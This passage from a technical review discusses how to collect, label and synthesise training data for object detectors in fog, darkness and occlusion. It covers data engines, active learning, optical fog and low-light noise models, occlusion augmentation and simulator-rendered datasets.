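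For a larger dataset, the specification is a target distribution. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA selected 3.1 million 20-second clips from its driving recordings to match a chosen mix of regions, traffic, speeds, road types, visibility, weather and lighting. NVIDIA used the clips to train a video generator, but the same method works for a detector.

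### Searching recordings: the AIDE data engine

A company with a fleet may already have the missing cases in its logs. It can narrow the search with timestamps and weather records, then use embeddings to rank the remaining images by similarity to a text description or an example image. The same search can be run on web images, which makes retrieval an alternative to image generation.

Liang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, automated the whole repair loop for kinds of objects that a detector had not learned, such as trailers and motorcyclists. It has four steps:

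1. A vision-language model describes street images, and the system looks for objects that the detector doesn't report.
2. A text search finds more images of those objects in a large unlabelled pool.
3. A second model draws boxes on them, CLIP filters out doubtful ones, and the detector trains on the rest.
4. A language model writes descriptions of varied test scenes, the system finds matching images, and people check the detector's output on them.

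Text search had a retrieval accuracy of 54.5%, compared with 18.9% for image similarity. This is presumably because image similarity compares the whole street scene rather than the one small object that matters.

The automatic labels were much less reliable. *AIDE*'s supplement (2024) reports that on average only 21% of the raw boxes for the five new classes were correct. Searching for relevant images first raised this to 26%, and filtering the boxes raised it to 46%. After filtering, 93% of the boxes for traffic cones were correct, but only 17% of those for construction vehicles were.

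Even so, the detector reached an average precision of 12.0 on the new classes without human labels. Adding about 147,000 unlabelled images from two other datasets to the search pool raised this to 19.8, at a cost of $2.40. Training with full human labels gave 24.1. Without the added images, having people check just ten images in the last step raised average precision from 12.0 to 14.2.

According to the supplement, a person searching by hand had to look through 874 images on average to find 50 of a wanted class, which cost $43.70 at ten seconds per image and $18 an hour. Liang and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $0.06 per box.

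AIDE's five test classes were all kinds of object that have a common name. "A pedestrian mostly hidden behind a van at night" is harder to search for because it describes a relation between two objects in poor light, and these results are little evidence of how well AIDE would handle it.

### Triggers in cars and active learning

Cars in use can also do some of the searching. The developer installs a rule, and the car saves a short clip whenever the rule is met, such as when the driver brakes hard for no reason the software can identify, or when radar tracks something the camera model does not detect. To find hidden pedestrians, a useful rule would be to save a clip whenever a pedestrian is first detected at close range. That person was probably there a second earlier, and the preceding frames may show them emerging from behind a van. Outsiders can't easily judge how well such rules work,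 because Liang and colleagues note that company data engines, such as those of Tesla and Cruise, are "often trade secrets".

Active learning lets the model's own uncertainty decide which images people should label. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, describe a system of this kind at NVIDIA. It runs several separately trained detectors on each image. If a detector gives probability p that an object is at some spot, its uncertainty is the entropy

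H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Mutual information, one of the scores tested, is the entropy of the detectors' average probability minus the average of their separate entropies. Suppose two detectors give 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1, while each detector's own entropy is 0.47, so the score is 0.53. If both give 0.5, the score is 0.

A label can resolve a confident disagreement between detectors, but when all of them give probabilities near 0.5, the image may contain too little information. The method fails if every detector confidently misses the same hidden pedestrian, because it then gives the image a score close to 0 and nobody looks at it.

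Haussmann and colleagues tested the system on pedestrians and cyclists at night. An ensemble of eight detectors selected 19,000 images from 2 million unlabelled night images, and human experts selected another 19,000. The researchers then trained detectors on each selection plus the existing data.

| Gain over the original detector | Expert selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| People, combined test set | +0.7% | +3.3% |
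| Bicycles, combined test set | +1.4% | +5.9% |
| People, expert-chosen test images only | +1.3% | +1.4% |
| Bicycles, expert-chosen test images only | +2.3% | +3.2% |

The large advantage in the top rows comes from a test set that includes images the ensemble picked. On the experts' images, the advantage in detecting people almost disappears. That test favours the experts' selection, so neither test is neutral. A random sample of night driving would have been neutral, which is a good reason to collect the reserved test portion without using the model to choose it. Labelling time for the two selections differed by less than 5%, and with active learning the experts didn't have to choose images.

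In an earlier experiment, the researchers let the system reselect hard images already in the training set. A detector trained on 402,000 distinct images, some of them repeated, scored 73.2, while one trained on all 850,000 images scored 69.0. How often a model trains on hard cases can therefore matter more than the size of the dataset, and repeating labelled images requires no new annotation.

### Recording trips and staged scenes

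If the logs don't contain the cases, someone has to go out and record them. Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019 and recorded 1.4 million frames. Although they chose the season and region to get bad weather, they labelled only about 1,000 frames in dense fog. They note that thick fog occurs in about 0.01% of typical driving in North America.

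Much of the data collected on a drive is useless. Bijelic and colleagues sampled one frame every ten seconds and discarded 45% of the frames, mostly because little changed in the scene, as when the car waited at a traffic light. Other discarded frames contained no objects or were recorded while snow or dirt covered a sensor.

Staging scenes gives more control. The same team acted out six scenes in a fog chamber, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of an oncoming car, with three fog densities and several kinds of lighting. In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a car drive itself along the same paths by day and by night on a closed 69-acre test field. It drove at about 9 miles an hour, past parked vehicles and street lamps that the team had arranged. Software then paired day and night images taken from positions within 5 cm of each other.

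Eight days of recording produced more than 60,000 images and 13,811 automatically generated pairs. Four people spent five hours each removing mismatched pairs, which left 9,538. These are excellent for studying the effect of light because almost nothing else differs within a pair. But every image comes from the same test field, which had little traffic, so the team labelled only cars, not pedestrians.

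### Labelling what people can barely see

ACDC and Dark Zurich deal with unreadable images by also recording the same place in good conditions. For ACDC, the team drove each route again on a clear day and used GPS to match the images. Annotators first labelled only what they were certain of in the bad image. They then looked at the clear image and the original video, filled in or corrected the rest, and left out anything still unclear. They marked a pixel as unreadable if its label changed between the two stages.

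This works well for kerbs, walls and signs. It helps less with pedestrians, because the person who stood behind the van at night is gone by day. For moving objects, the video is more useful evidence, because the person may step into the light a moment later.

Labelling an image at this level of detail takes 3.3 hours, which costs about $59 at the $18 an hour assumed for AIDE. Four bounding boxes at $0.06 each cost $0.24, though boxes in dark images probably take longer than average to draw.

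Bijelic and colleagues had annotators draw 3D boxes in the combined lidar and radar data, up to 80 metres away, then project them into the camera image and tighten them. The annotators also recorded how much of each object was hidden and which sensors could see it. Developers of a camera-only detector can use these visibility tags to leave out a pedestrian that only the lidar picked up. The lidar performed so badly in the fog chamber that annotators drew 2D boxes on the images instead.

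The cheapest option is to have a large model label the data. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) used SAM3 to label recordings from four routes in fog, rain, snow, low sun and darkness. SAM3 finds objects named in a text prompt but is too slow to run in a car, so the paper used its labels to train a small detector, YOLOv8. On 750 hand-labelled images, this training raised YOLOv8's mAP from 34.2 to 50.2, compared with 56.1 for SAM3.

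Part of that gain probably came from the detector getting used to the cameras and routes rather than the weather. The original YOLOv8 was trained on general photographs, while the new training images came from the same pool of recordings as the test images. The researchers did not include a version trained only on clear-weather frames, which would have separated these effects. The largest gain, 32.7 points in direct sunlight on residential streets, was measured on 30 test images.

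Automatic labels are also least accurate where developers need them most. SAM3 scored only 26.8 on unlit highways, so many of its labels there must have been missing or wrong. A team would still need people to check the labels for the invented detector's hidden pedestrians.

### How much hard data exists

Public datasets have grown, but they still contain little data from difficult conditions. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) found that several widely used datasets include night and rain, while fewer document fog, snow, glare or reflections on wet roads. Recent additions include *DrivIng* (2026), which covers one 18 km route by day, at dusk and at night, and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, which *CROWD* (2026) lists at 1,727 hours from 25 countries.

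| Dataset | Size | Hard conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, pixel-labelled part | 10,000 images | 13%: 765 snow, 345 night, 213 rain, 23 fog | Sakaridis and colleagues |
| ACDC | 4,006 labelled images | All: a quarter each of fog, night, rain and snow | Sakaridis and colleagues |
| Seeing Through Fog, road scenes | About 11,500 labelled frames | About half: 4,000 snow or rain, 2,000 fog | Bijelic and colleagues |
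| S2R-Bench | 10,117 labelled frames | 3,404 snow, 1,604 fog, 600 strong light | Wang and colleagues |
| PhysicalAI-AV | 1,727 hours | Day and night, share not listed | *CROWD* |
| DrivIng | 63,043 labelled frames | 31% night, 32% dusk | *DrivIng* |
| DarkDriving | 9,538 image pairs | Half night, only cars labelled | Wang and colleagues |
| Gohari and colleagues' recordings | 156,345 images, 750 labelled by hand | 24 of 25 scenarios | Gohari and colleagues |

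The share of night images can vary greatly within one dataset. About 40% of the BDD100K images with object boxes show night scenes, but only 3% of those with pixel labels do. Frame counts also overstate variety. DrivIng's 19,705 night frames come from a single drive of about 33 minutes.

### What collection cannot reach

Some scenes are too dangerous to record on purpose, such as a child running out from behind a van in front of a moving car at night. A team can use a dummy, but then the detector trains on images of dummies instead of children. Other scenes are private. Training a robot to work in homes or hospital wards requires images of people who may reasonably refuse to be filmed, and those who agree may not be typical.

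Bad weather also leaves fewer of the objects that developers want to record. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, point out that fewer people and vehicles are on the streets in fog. The counts published by Bijelic and colleagues fit this, with about 4.4 labelled pedestrians per frame in clear weather and 0.7 in dense fog. Some of the difference may be because the fog hid people from the annotators or because the routes differed. At 0.7 per frame, a thousand dense-fog frames contain about 700 labelled pedestrians, of whom only some will be half hidden and fewer still out at night.

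A recording team also cannot choose how thick the fog is on an ordinary street. *FogDrive* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to repeat comparisons at the same fog severity. A fog chamber allows such comparisons, but only for a handful of staged scenes.

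## Altering real images with rules and optical models

When a hard case is too rare or dangerous to record, developers can often make a substitute by fogging, darkening or partly covering an existing photograph. Some of these alterations are not meant to resemble real road scenes, while others use equations for how light travels through fog or how a sensor measures it. Both kinds can make models more robust, though often under fewer conditions than initial benchmark results suggest, and strong alterations can make the original labels wrong.

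### General-purpose alterations

Most of the common methods come from image classification, where the model gives one label to a whole picture. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) describes and compares many of them.

| Alteration | What the software does | What the model learns | Weakness it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Erasing | Blanks out a random rectangle | To use whichever parts of an object remain | Partly hidden objects |
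| Noise patches | Adds random noise to part of the image | To depend less on fine pixel detail | Sensor noise |
| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels in the same proportions | To change its confidence gradually | Overconfidence on unclear images |
| CutMix | Pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels | To recognise an object from a fragment | Partly hidden objects |
| AugMix | Applies several chains of simple changes to copies of an image, then blends the copies | To ignore many mild distortions | Blur and noise |
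| Style transfer | Replaces colours and textures with those of a painting | To rely on shape | Changes that spoil texture |

Style transfer is the only one of these that needs a neural network. The network turns the photograph into features c and the painting into features s. It then gives the photograph's features the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's:

σ(s) × (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s).

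A second network turns the result back into an image. The layout of the street stays the same, but asphalt and cloth now look like brushstrokes.

Altering training images requires more care with labels for detectors than for classifiers. If the software rotates or stretches an image, it has to transform the bounding boxes in the same way, and if it blends two street scenes, it has to keep the boxes from both.

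### Why gains depend on similarity

Training a model on one alteration does not necessarily make it robust to another. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained part of this by treating an image as a sum of waves. High frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, such as noise and sharp edges. Low frequencies are gradual changes over large areas, such as haze. The researchers trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, another on the same photographs with added noise, and a third with AutoAugment, a mix of image changes that a search algorithm had picked for accuracy on clean images.

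| Test images | Accuracy, no added alterations | Accuracy, noise | Accuracy, AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Simulated fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |

Training on noise made the model ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark. Fog and low contrast disturb those patterns, so accuracy fell by 18 points on foggy images and 25 points on low-contrast ones.

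Yin and colleagues trained a model on low-frequency noise with the same frequency statistics as their simulated fog, and its accuracy in the thickest fog dropped from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a model cannot learn to ignore low frequencies because natural images carry so much of their information there. Matching the frequency statistics of fog is evidently not enough, and the training images may have to look like fog.

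Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much the resemblance between training alterations and test corruptions matters. They described each alteration by the average change it causes in a network's features, and measured the distance from each corruption to the nearest alteration in the training set. They trained classifiers on all 512 combinations of nine basic changes and found that smaller distances tended to go with fewer errors. The rank correlation between distance and error exceeded 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. One model coped better with motion blur although it had never trained on blur, because overlaying shifted copies of an image produces a similar effect.

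A good benchmark score is hard to interpret because the training alterations may happen to resemble the test. Mintun and colleagues built ten new corruptions that looked unlike the usual ones but were equally hard for an ordinary model. Training with noise added in square patches cut the error from 58.1% to 49.3% on the usual benchmark, but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the new corruptions. AugMix kept more of its advantage, with errors of 49.2% on the old set and 52.4% on the new one.

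Only a small fraction of the training images has to resemble a corruption for the model to handle it, and adding unrelated alterations usually does little harm as long as a similar one is present. Noise lowered accuracy in fog when it was the only alteration used in training. A team can therefore put fog, darkness and hidden objects into one training set. However, the distance measure predicted errors poorly for changes in brightness and for AutoAugment on fog.

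The same pattern is visible in newer results. Siedel and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR-100, another set of tiny photographs, using both the usual corruptions and the dissimilar type:

| Training alterations | Clean accuracy | Usual corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 77.4% | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Random Erasing | 80.3% | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 82.2% | 53.0% | 58.1% |
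| AugMix | 78.8% | 63.0% | 58.3% |
| TrivialAugment (randomly chosen simple changes) | 81.9% | 65.0% | 58.6% |
| TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise | 81.8% | 71.2% | 61.3% |
| TrivialAugment, style transfer and generated images | 82.4% | 71.1% | 61.6% |

Random Erasing hardly helped on the usual corruptions, none of which blanks out part of the image. It added almost 6 points on the dissimilar corruptions, which include a checkerboard that blanks out parts of the image. The three-part combination in the second-last row gained 23 points on the usual corruptions and 15 on the dissimilar ones, a smaller drop than with noise patches. Each figure is the best of three runs, and differences of a point or less mean little.

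Augmentation is still a main way to make models robust to corruptions, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), but large-scale pretraining is now an alternative. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a very large dataset can make it considerably more robust than training from scratch. Siedel and colleagues' results suggest that pretrained models gain less from simple alterations. On TinyImageNet, combining TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise raised accuracy on corrupted images from 21.6% to 34.4% for a network trained from scratch, but only from 54.6% to 57.7% for a pretrained one. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining, because TinyImageNet is a subset of the images used to pretrain the second network.

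### Fog in camera images

Since fog responds badly to generic noise, it is worth simulating properly. Droplets do two things to light on its way to the camera. They scatter some of the object's light out of the path, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. Suppose that each metre of fog removes a fraction β of the light and adds the same fraction of A, the brightness of the fog itself. The brightness I then changes along the path s as

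dI/ds = −βI + βA.

Starting from the object's true brightness J and following the light over a distance d gives

I = Jt + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd).

The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Two surfaces at the same distance receive the same added light A(1 − t), so the contrast between them, meaning their difference in brightness, shrinks to t times its original size.

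Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t has fallen to 5%. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05, where V is the visibility, gives β ≈ 3/V. With a visibility of 150 m, β is 0.02 per metre. An object 50 m away keeps exp(−1), or 37%, of its contrast, and one 100 m away keeps exp(−2), or about 14%.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 25 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 78% | 61% | 37% |
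| 150 m | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 100 m | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% | 0.25% |

For example, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, a dark coat has a value of 40 and the wall behind it has a value of 100, with both 50 m away. In fog with a brightness of 200 and a visibility of 150 m, the coat brightens to 141 and the wall to 163, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 to 22.

The photograph supplies the clear image J and the developer chooses the visibility. That leaves the distance d and the atmospheric light A, which are both hard to get right. Mohamed and Huang, who built the fog simulator Clear2Fog, compared two ways of estimating each pixel's distance. A method guided by lidar was more accurate on KITTI, with a typical error of 1.9 m against 3.9 m for a network that uses only the photograph. But lidar gets no return from the sky, and the lidar-guided method placed parts of the sky 40 to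 50 m away, which left clear sky above a foggy street. Mohamed and Huang chose the photograph-only network because it placed the sky thousands of metres away.

Many methods set the atmospheric light, A, by sampling a bright, distant pixel, which produces blue fog under a blue sky. Real fog droplets scatter all colours about equally, and Mohamed and Huang confirmed that the fog in more than 2,000 real daytime images is close to neutral grey. Their software sets the three colour channels of A to the same value and keeps its brightness within the range of those images.

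The equation assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and equally bright in every direction. *A-BDD* notes that an earlier simulator of this type lacks the halos that form around lamps. The assumption of even brightness fails at night, when the light comes from headlamps and street lamps and the glow is strongest around them. The developers of the invented detector could use this model for foggy days but not foggy nights.

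### Fog in lidar data

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the echo from a solid object at distance d keeps exp(−2βd) of its clear-air strength. At 150 m visibility, an object 50 m away returns 14% of its usual signal, while a camera would keep 37% of the contrast. At 50 m visibility, the echo falls to 5% at 25 m, which is about as far as Bijelic and colleagues' lidar reached in similar fog.

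Along with the weakened echo, the sensor receives light reflected by the droplets, most of it from close range. The simulator that Mohamed and Huang adopted calculates both returns for each point and keeps the stronger one. If that is the object's echo, the point stays where it was with a lower intensity. Otherwise, the software moves the point to the nearer distance at which the droplets' return peaks. A distant car can thus vanish from the data while a ghost point appears in front of the sensor. Clear2Fog uses the same visibility setting for the camera and the lidar, so a detector that combines them receives matching fog in both instead of a foggy image with a clear lidar scan.

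### Low light as missing electrons

Dividing every pixel value by 100 makes a daytime photograph look dark, but it does not make it look like a photograph taken in the dark. Light arrives as separate photons, and the sensor counts the electrons they release. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of √N. The circuitry that reads out the count adds its own error, the read noise r, whatever the light. The signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel is therefore

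N / √(N + r²).

With a read noise of 3 electrons, the ratio behaves like this:

| Mean electrons | Photon noise | Total noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 31 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

Darkening a finished image from 1,000 electrons to the equivalent of 10 divides the signal and the noise by the same factor. Apart from some rounding, the signal-to-noise ratio stays near 31, so the image is darker but still clean. Training on such images doesn't expose a detector to the grain it will have to handle at night.

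The raw-image method of Pais and colleagues reproduces the grain of low-light images. A raw pixel value equals the number of electrons times a gain, plus a fixed offset and read noise. With a gain of 2 and an offset of 512, a pixel value of 2,512 corresponds to about 1,000 electrons. To simulate a hundredth of the light, software keeps each electron with a probability of 1%, which leaves about 10, give or take 3. It then accounts for read noise at the new light level and converts the count back into a pixel value near 532. The method can also produce training data.

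Most driving datasets contain only processed images, in which the camera has already adjusted brightness and colour. Software can estimate the raw sensor values from these images, but this adds errors. Labelled datasets of true raw images are small, containing thousands of images compared with ImageNet's million.

Reducing the electron count in a daytime image also doesn't reproduce night lighting. The dimmed street is still lit evenly by the sky, while a real night street has bright cones from headlamps, dark gaps between them and reflections on wet paint. The method therefore suits a detector that fails because of noise, but is less likely to help if the detector fails because its training images included no people lit from the knees down.

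### When inherited labels become false

In Mohamed and Huang's training data, every foggy image kept its original boxes, including scenes with a visibility of only 50 m. At that visibility, an object 100 m away retains 0.25% of its contrast. A black car in front of a white wall has the greatest contrast possible in an image with values from 0 to 255, but at that distance the two would differ by only 0.6 of a brightness step. The training data may therefore include boxes around cars that have practically disappeared after rounding.

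Software can find most of these boxes automatically. It already has the distance of each object and the density of the fog, so it can calculate t for every box and flag those below a limit, such as 5%. Marking these regions as "ignore", so that detections there don't affect training, is safer than deleting the boxes, because deleting the box around a faintly visible car trains the detector to treat faint cars as background. The 5% limit is a convention for human eyes, and a white van on a dark road remains visible at a lower t than a grey coat against a wall. Developers could find a better limit by showing annotators some of the altered images without boxes and recording the t at which they stop finding the objects.

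In low light, labels stay valid at lower light levels than the signal-to-noise ratio of single pixels suggests. Averaging n pixels improves the ratio by √n, so a uniform patch of 400 pixels, each with a ratio of 2.3, has a combined ratio of about 46. A person can therefore be clearly visible even when every pixel of their coat is very noisy. This is consistent with the earlier result that a detector still found some people at 3 electrons per pixel when the gain was raised. A limit on how far to darken an image should therefore depend on the object's size as well as its brightness.

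Altered test images need the same limits.

### Covering objects on purpose

For the invented detector, the most relevant alteration is covering pedestrians. The simplest way is to draw a flat black shape over them. The alternative is to cut real objects, such as chairs or bicycles, out of other photographs and paste them over the pedestrians.

Sárándi, Linder and colleagues (2018), in *How Robust is 3D Human Pose Estimation to Occlusion?*, compared flat shapes with pasted objects for training a model that locates a person's joints. They trained versions with black circles, rectangles, bars or pasted objects, then tested each version on all four. Training with circles protected the model against every other flat shape but barely helped when real objects covered the person. Training with pasted objects helped against both shapes and objects, including objects absent from training.

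Those test occlusions were all artificial, but the same study contains a hint about real ones because its test recordings include people on chairs, the only objects in the dataset that hide anyone. For the action "sitting down", the average joint error was 91 mm with no added occlusion, 71 mm after training with a single black rectangle and 73 mm after training with pasted objects. The black rectangle therefore worked at least as well as pasted objects on this one real obstacle. Sitting down also involves unusual poses, so the chair may not explain all of the improvement. Pasted objects are still the safer choice because they worked against more kinds of obstacle, but there is little evidence that they do better on real scenes. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) sets up a test of the same question for vehicles, comparing realistic camouflage with black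 bars that cover 20 to 40% of the image.

Choosing how often to cover people with obstacles is a smaller problem. In *Synthetic Occlusion Augmentation with Volumetric Heatmaps for the 2018 ECCV PoseTrack Challenge* (2018), adding obstacles to only 10% of training images reduced the error by 8.2 mm, and the error kept falling until about 70% of images had them.

#### Boxes, masks and what to paste

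After pasting, the software has to update the labels. A segmentation mask loses every pixel that the new object covers. The bounding box stays the same if the dataset's boxes enclose the whole body, including hidden parts, but has to shrink if they enclose only what is visible. For example, if a pasted car bonnet covers the lower 60 rows of a pedestrian's box that is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, the visible part fits a 40-by-40 box. The IoU of the two boxes is 0.4, so a detector that has learned one convention would fail under the other even when it finds the person.

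If the pasted object belongs to a class the detector looks for, such as cars, it needs its own box. *Category-Level Pose Retrieval with Contrastive Features Learnt with Occlusion Augmentation* (2022) pastes one to eight objects over each image but excludes any of the same class as the target, so that a pasted chair never hides the chair the model has to assess.

Some teams also limit how much of a person they cover. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) adds occlusion only when more than half of the pedestrian remains visible. This keeps the labels accurate, but it would not help the invented detector, which is weak on people who are more than half hidden. Its developers would have to cover between 50 and 90% of each person, as their specification requires, and mark anyone hidden more than that as "ignore".

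Pasted obstacles should also be things that hide people on real streets. A parked van cut from another night image by the same camera, resting on the road and large enough to look closer than the pedestrian, is a better obstacle than a floating sofa. The detector may learn that a visible seam around the van means a person is behind it. Pasting the same vans into scenes with no pedestrian removes that clue.

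Another technique, pasting more of the target objects into training images, can make a detector worse. In *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025), a detector trained only on real images scored 37.4%, while one also trained on plain cut-and-paste images scored 34.9%. Methods that placed the objects more carefully, some using generative models, scored between 42.2% and 50.4%.

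### A-BDD on real rain

The tests of fog and noise so far mostly used simulated corruptions, but *A-BDD* includes a test on real bad weather. Its 35 sets contain the same 1,820 clear daytime images with different effects added, each effect at five strengths. To add rain, the software turns the sky grey, draws streaks with a particle simulator, uses estimated distances to compute reflections on the road, and in some sets adds droplets on the lens.

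The researchers started with a segmentation model trained on BDD100K. It scored a mean IoU of 61.4 on ordinary images from that dataset and 50.7 on real rain images from ACDC. They then trained a separate copy on each altered set for 30 more rounds and tested each copy on the same real rain images.

| Altered images used | Mean IoU on real rain |
|---|---|
| None | 50.7 |
| Rain streaks, strength 2 (best of 35) | 52.1 |
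| Rain streaks, strength 5 | 51.6 |
| Sun glare and shadows, strength 4 | 51.3 |
| Puddles, strength 5 | 50.8 |
| Dense fog, strength 5 | 49.3 |
| All rain effects combined, strength 5 | 48.4 |

The best set raised the score by 1.4 points, out of a gap of almost 11. The paper reports this gain as 2.8%, relative to the starting score. Some classes improved more, with relative gains above 10% for walls, traffic lights, buses and motorcycles. Of the 35 sets, 23 raised the score, most of them by less than a point.

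Even this result is probably too favourable, because for each set the researchers kept whichever of the 30 rounds scored best on the same rain images they used for the final result. They also did not train a copy of the model on the 1,820 unaltered images, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The sun-glare results also suggest this, since copies trained on those sets, which contain no rain, did slightly better on real rain on average than copies trained on the puddle sets.

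Scores dropped most under the harshest effects. With combined rain, the score fell from 50.8 at strength 1 to 48.4 at strength 5, and with dense fog it fell from 50.7 to 49.3. False labels could be one cause, since thick fog and lens droplets hide the most. Training each copy only on altered images, without any clear ones, may be another. The researchers did not test on real fog, so the fog result is not a fair test of the fog model.

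To avoid training a model on every candidate alteration, *A-BDD* recommends choosing among them with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of a network's features over two sets of images. Across the 35 sets, the score tended to fall as the distance to real rain grew (a correlation of −0.77). Almost all of that correlation comes from the harsh sets. Among the 26 sets with a distance below 130, the negative correlation disappears (it is about +0.2), and the best set was slightly further from real rain than the unaltered training images were. Developers can therefore use the distance to rule out extreme settings, but not to choose among mild ones. Siedel and colleagues found it just as unhelpful for generated images, where style transfer made the distance much worse but improved the trained models.

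Simulated fog images that people prefer do not necessarily train better detectors. Viewers preferred Clear2Fog's images to those of an older fog simulator in 93% of comparisons, but when Mohamed and Huang gave both methods the same distance estimates, detectors trained on the two kinds of fog did about equally well on real fog.

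## Rendering scenes in a simulator

A simulator draws each image from a 3D description of the scene, so it can relight a street with headlamps or show it from another angle. These changes are hard to make to a photograph, though software can darken one or cover a pedestrian in it.

### From a 3D scene to a labelled image

Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026), in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, describe a typical rendering program, which makes training images of industrial parts. For each scene, the program does the following:

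1. It chooses the surrounding light and the material of the table.
2. It places a camera and three lamps at random within set limits.
3. It picks objects and tries up to 1,000 positions for each, until most of the object is in view and it touches nothing else.
4. It lets the objects fall under simulated gravity until they lie still.
5. It traces light through the scene to compute the colour of each pixel.

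A sensor model determines how the scene becomes data. For a camera, it sets the resolution, field of view and focus blur, and it can add noise. For a lidar, it sends out simulated rays and records how far each one travels before hitting something. CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, offers camera and lidar models, along with towns, traffic and weather.

As it draws a scene, the program records which object produced each pixel, so it can write out boxes, outlines and distances without an annotator. It can also label the parts of objects that are hidden from the camera. Suppose a pedestrian covers 2,000 pixels when the program draws them alone, and 600 once it adds a van in front. The pedestrian is 70% hidden, but the program still has the outline of the whole body, so it can box all of it or only the visible part.

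Simulated scenes still need a rule for which objects to label, and that rule can miss visible objects or include hidden ones. *FogDrive*, a dataset made in CARLA, labels a vehicle if it is within 100 m and at least five simulated lidar points hit it. Its creators checked the boxes against the pixel records of 8,096 images. The boxes covered at least 99% of vehicles within about 40 m, but only 72% of those 70 to 100 m away, which few lidar points reach. About 5% of the boxes marked vehicles that the camera could not see, because the lidar is mounted elsewhere on the car and its rays got past walls and fences.

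### Changing one condition at a time

With a fixed random seed, SynthRender produces the same scenes every time, so developers can change one setting and keep the rest fixed. To test the invented detector, they could render a pedestrian behind a van at noon, then lower the sun, switch on the headlamps and render the same moment again. They could then move the van forward in small steps until it hides 90% of the person. Scoring the detector on every combination of lighting and van position would show whether it fails because of the darkness, because the van hides the person, or only when both occur together.

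*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) uses CARLA to make matching images of the same scenes in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness. FogDrive makes matching scenes for fog on a larger scale. It contains 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about 133,000 frames, in four aligned versions with the same traffic and labels. One version is clear, and the other three have visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 m. Software adds fog to the camera and lidar data with the equations described earlier. It leaves the radar data unchanged because fog droplets, at most 0.04 mm wide, hardly affect radar waves, which are about 4 mm long. Half the scenes take place at night, but these are separate drives, so the dataset isolates the effect of fog but not of darkness.

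### What the FogDrive experiments found

The researchers first tested whether to train a detector on one fog density or several. They trained two 3D vehicle detectors, one using only lidar and one also using cameras, on four selections of scenes. The small mix used 24% of the training scenes, spread over the three densities. Each single-density set used 20%, and the large mix used 60%. The table gives mAP at each test visibility.

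| Training fog | Lidar, 165 m | Lidar, 100 m | Lidar, 50 m | Lidar and camera, 165 m | Lidar and camera, 100 m | Lidar and camera, 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light only | 91.3 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| Dense only | 89.6 | 84.5 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 77.6 |
| Small mix | 92.8 | 87.4 | 78.3 | 89.3 | 86.5 | 75.0 |
| Large mix | 91.6 | 89.2 | 75.8 | 90.8 | 85.7 | 72.4 |

One of the two mixes came first in five of the six columns, but having two mixes gave mixing an extra chance to come first in each column, which weakens the evidence. The small mix alone beat both single-density sets in four columns, and its average over all six was only 0.9 points above that of light fog. The researchers also used the test data to choose the best training checkpoint for each cell, which makes small differences less reliable. Mixing is still a sensible default, since nobody can know in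 advance how thick the next fog will be.

The second experiment compared training on foggy images with removing the fog before detection. A camera-based detector trained and tested on clear images scored 69.2. In fog, the options scored as follows:

| Method | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on clear images | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| The same detector after the best fog removal | 62.7 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
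| Detector trained on fog of that density | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

Training the detector on foggy images worked much better than removing the fog with software. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, because the detector used with the fog-removal software had been trained only on clear images. The researchers did not test a detector trained on defogged images.

They also trained a neural network on FogDrive's own image pairs. It restored the clear images far more accurately than a simple method from 2009, but detectors did no better on its output than on the simple method's.

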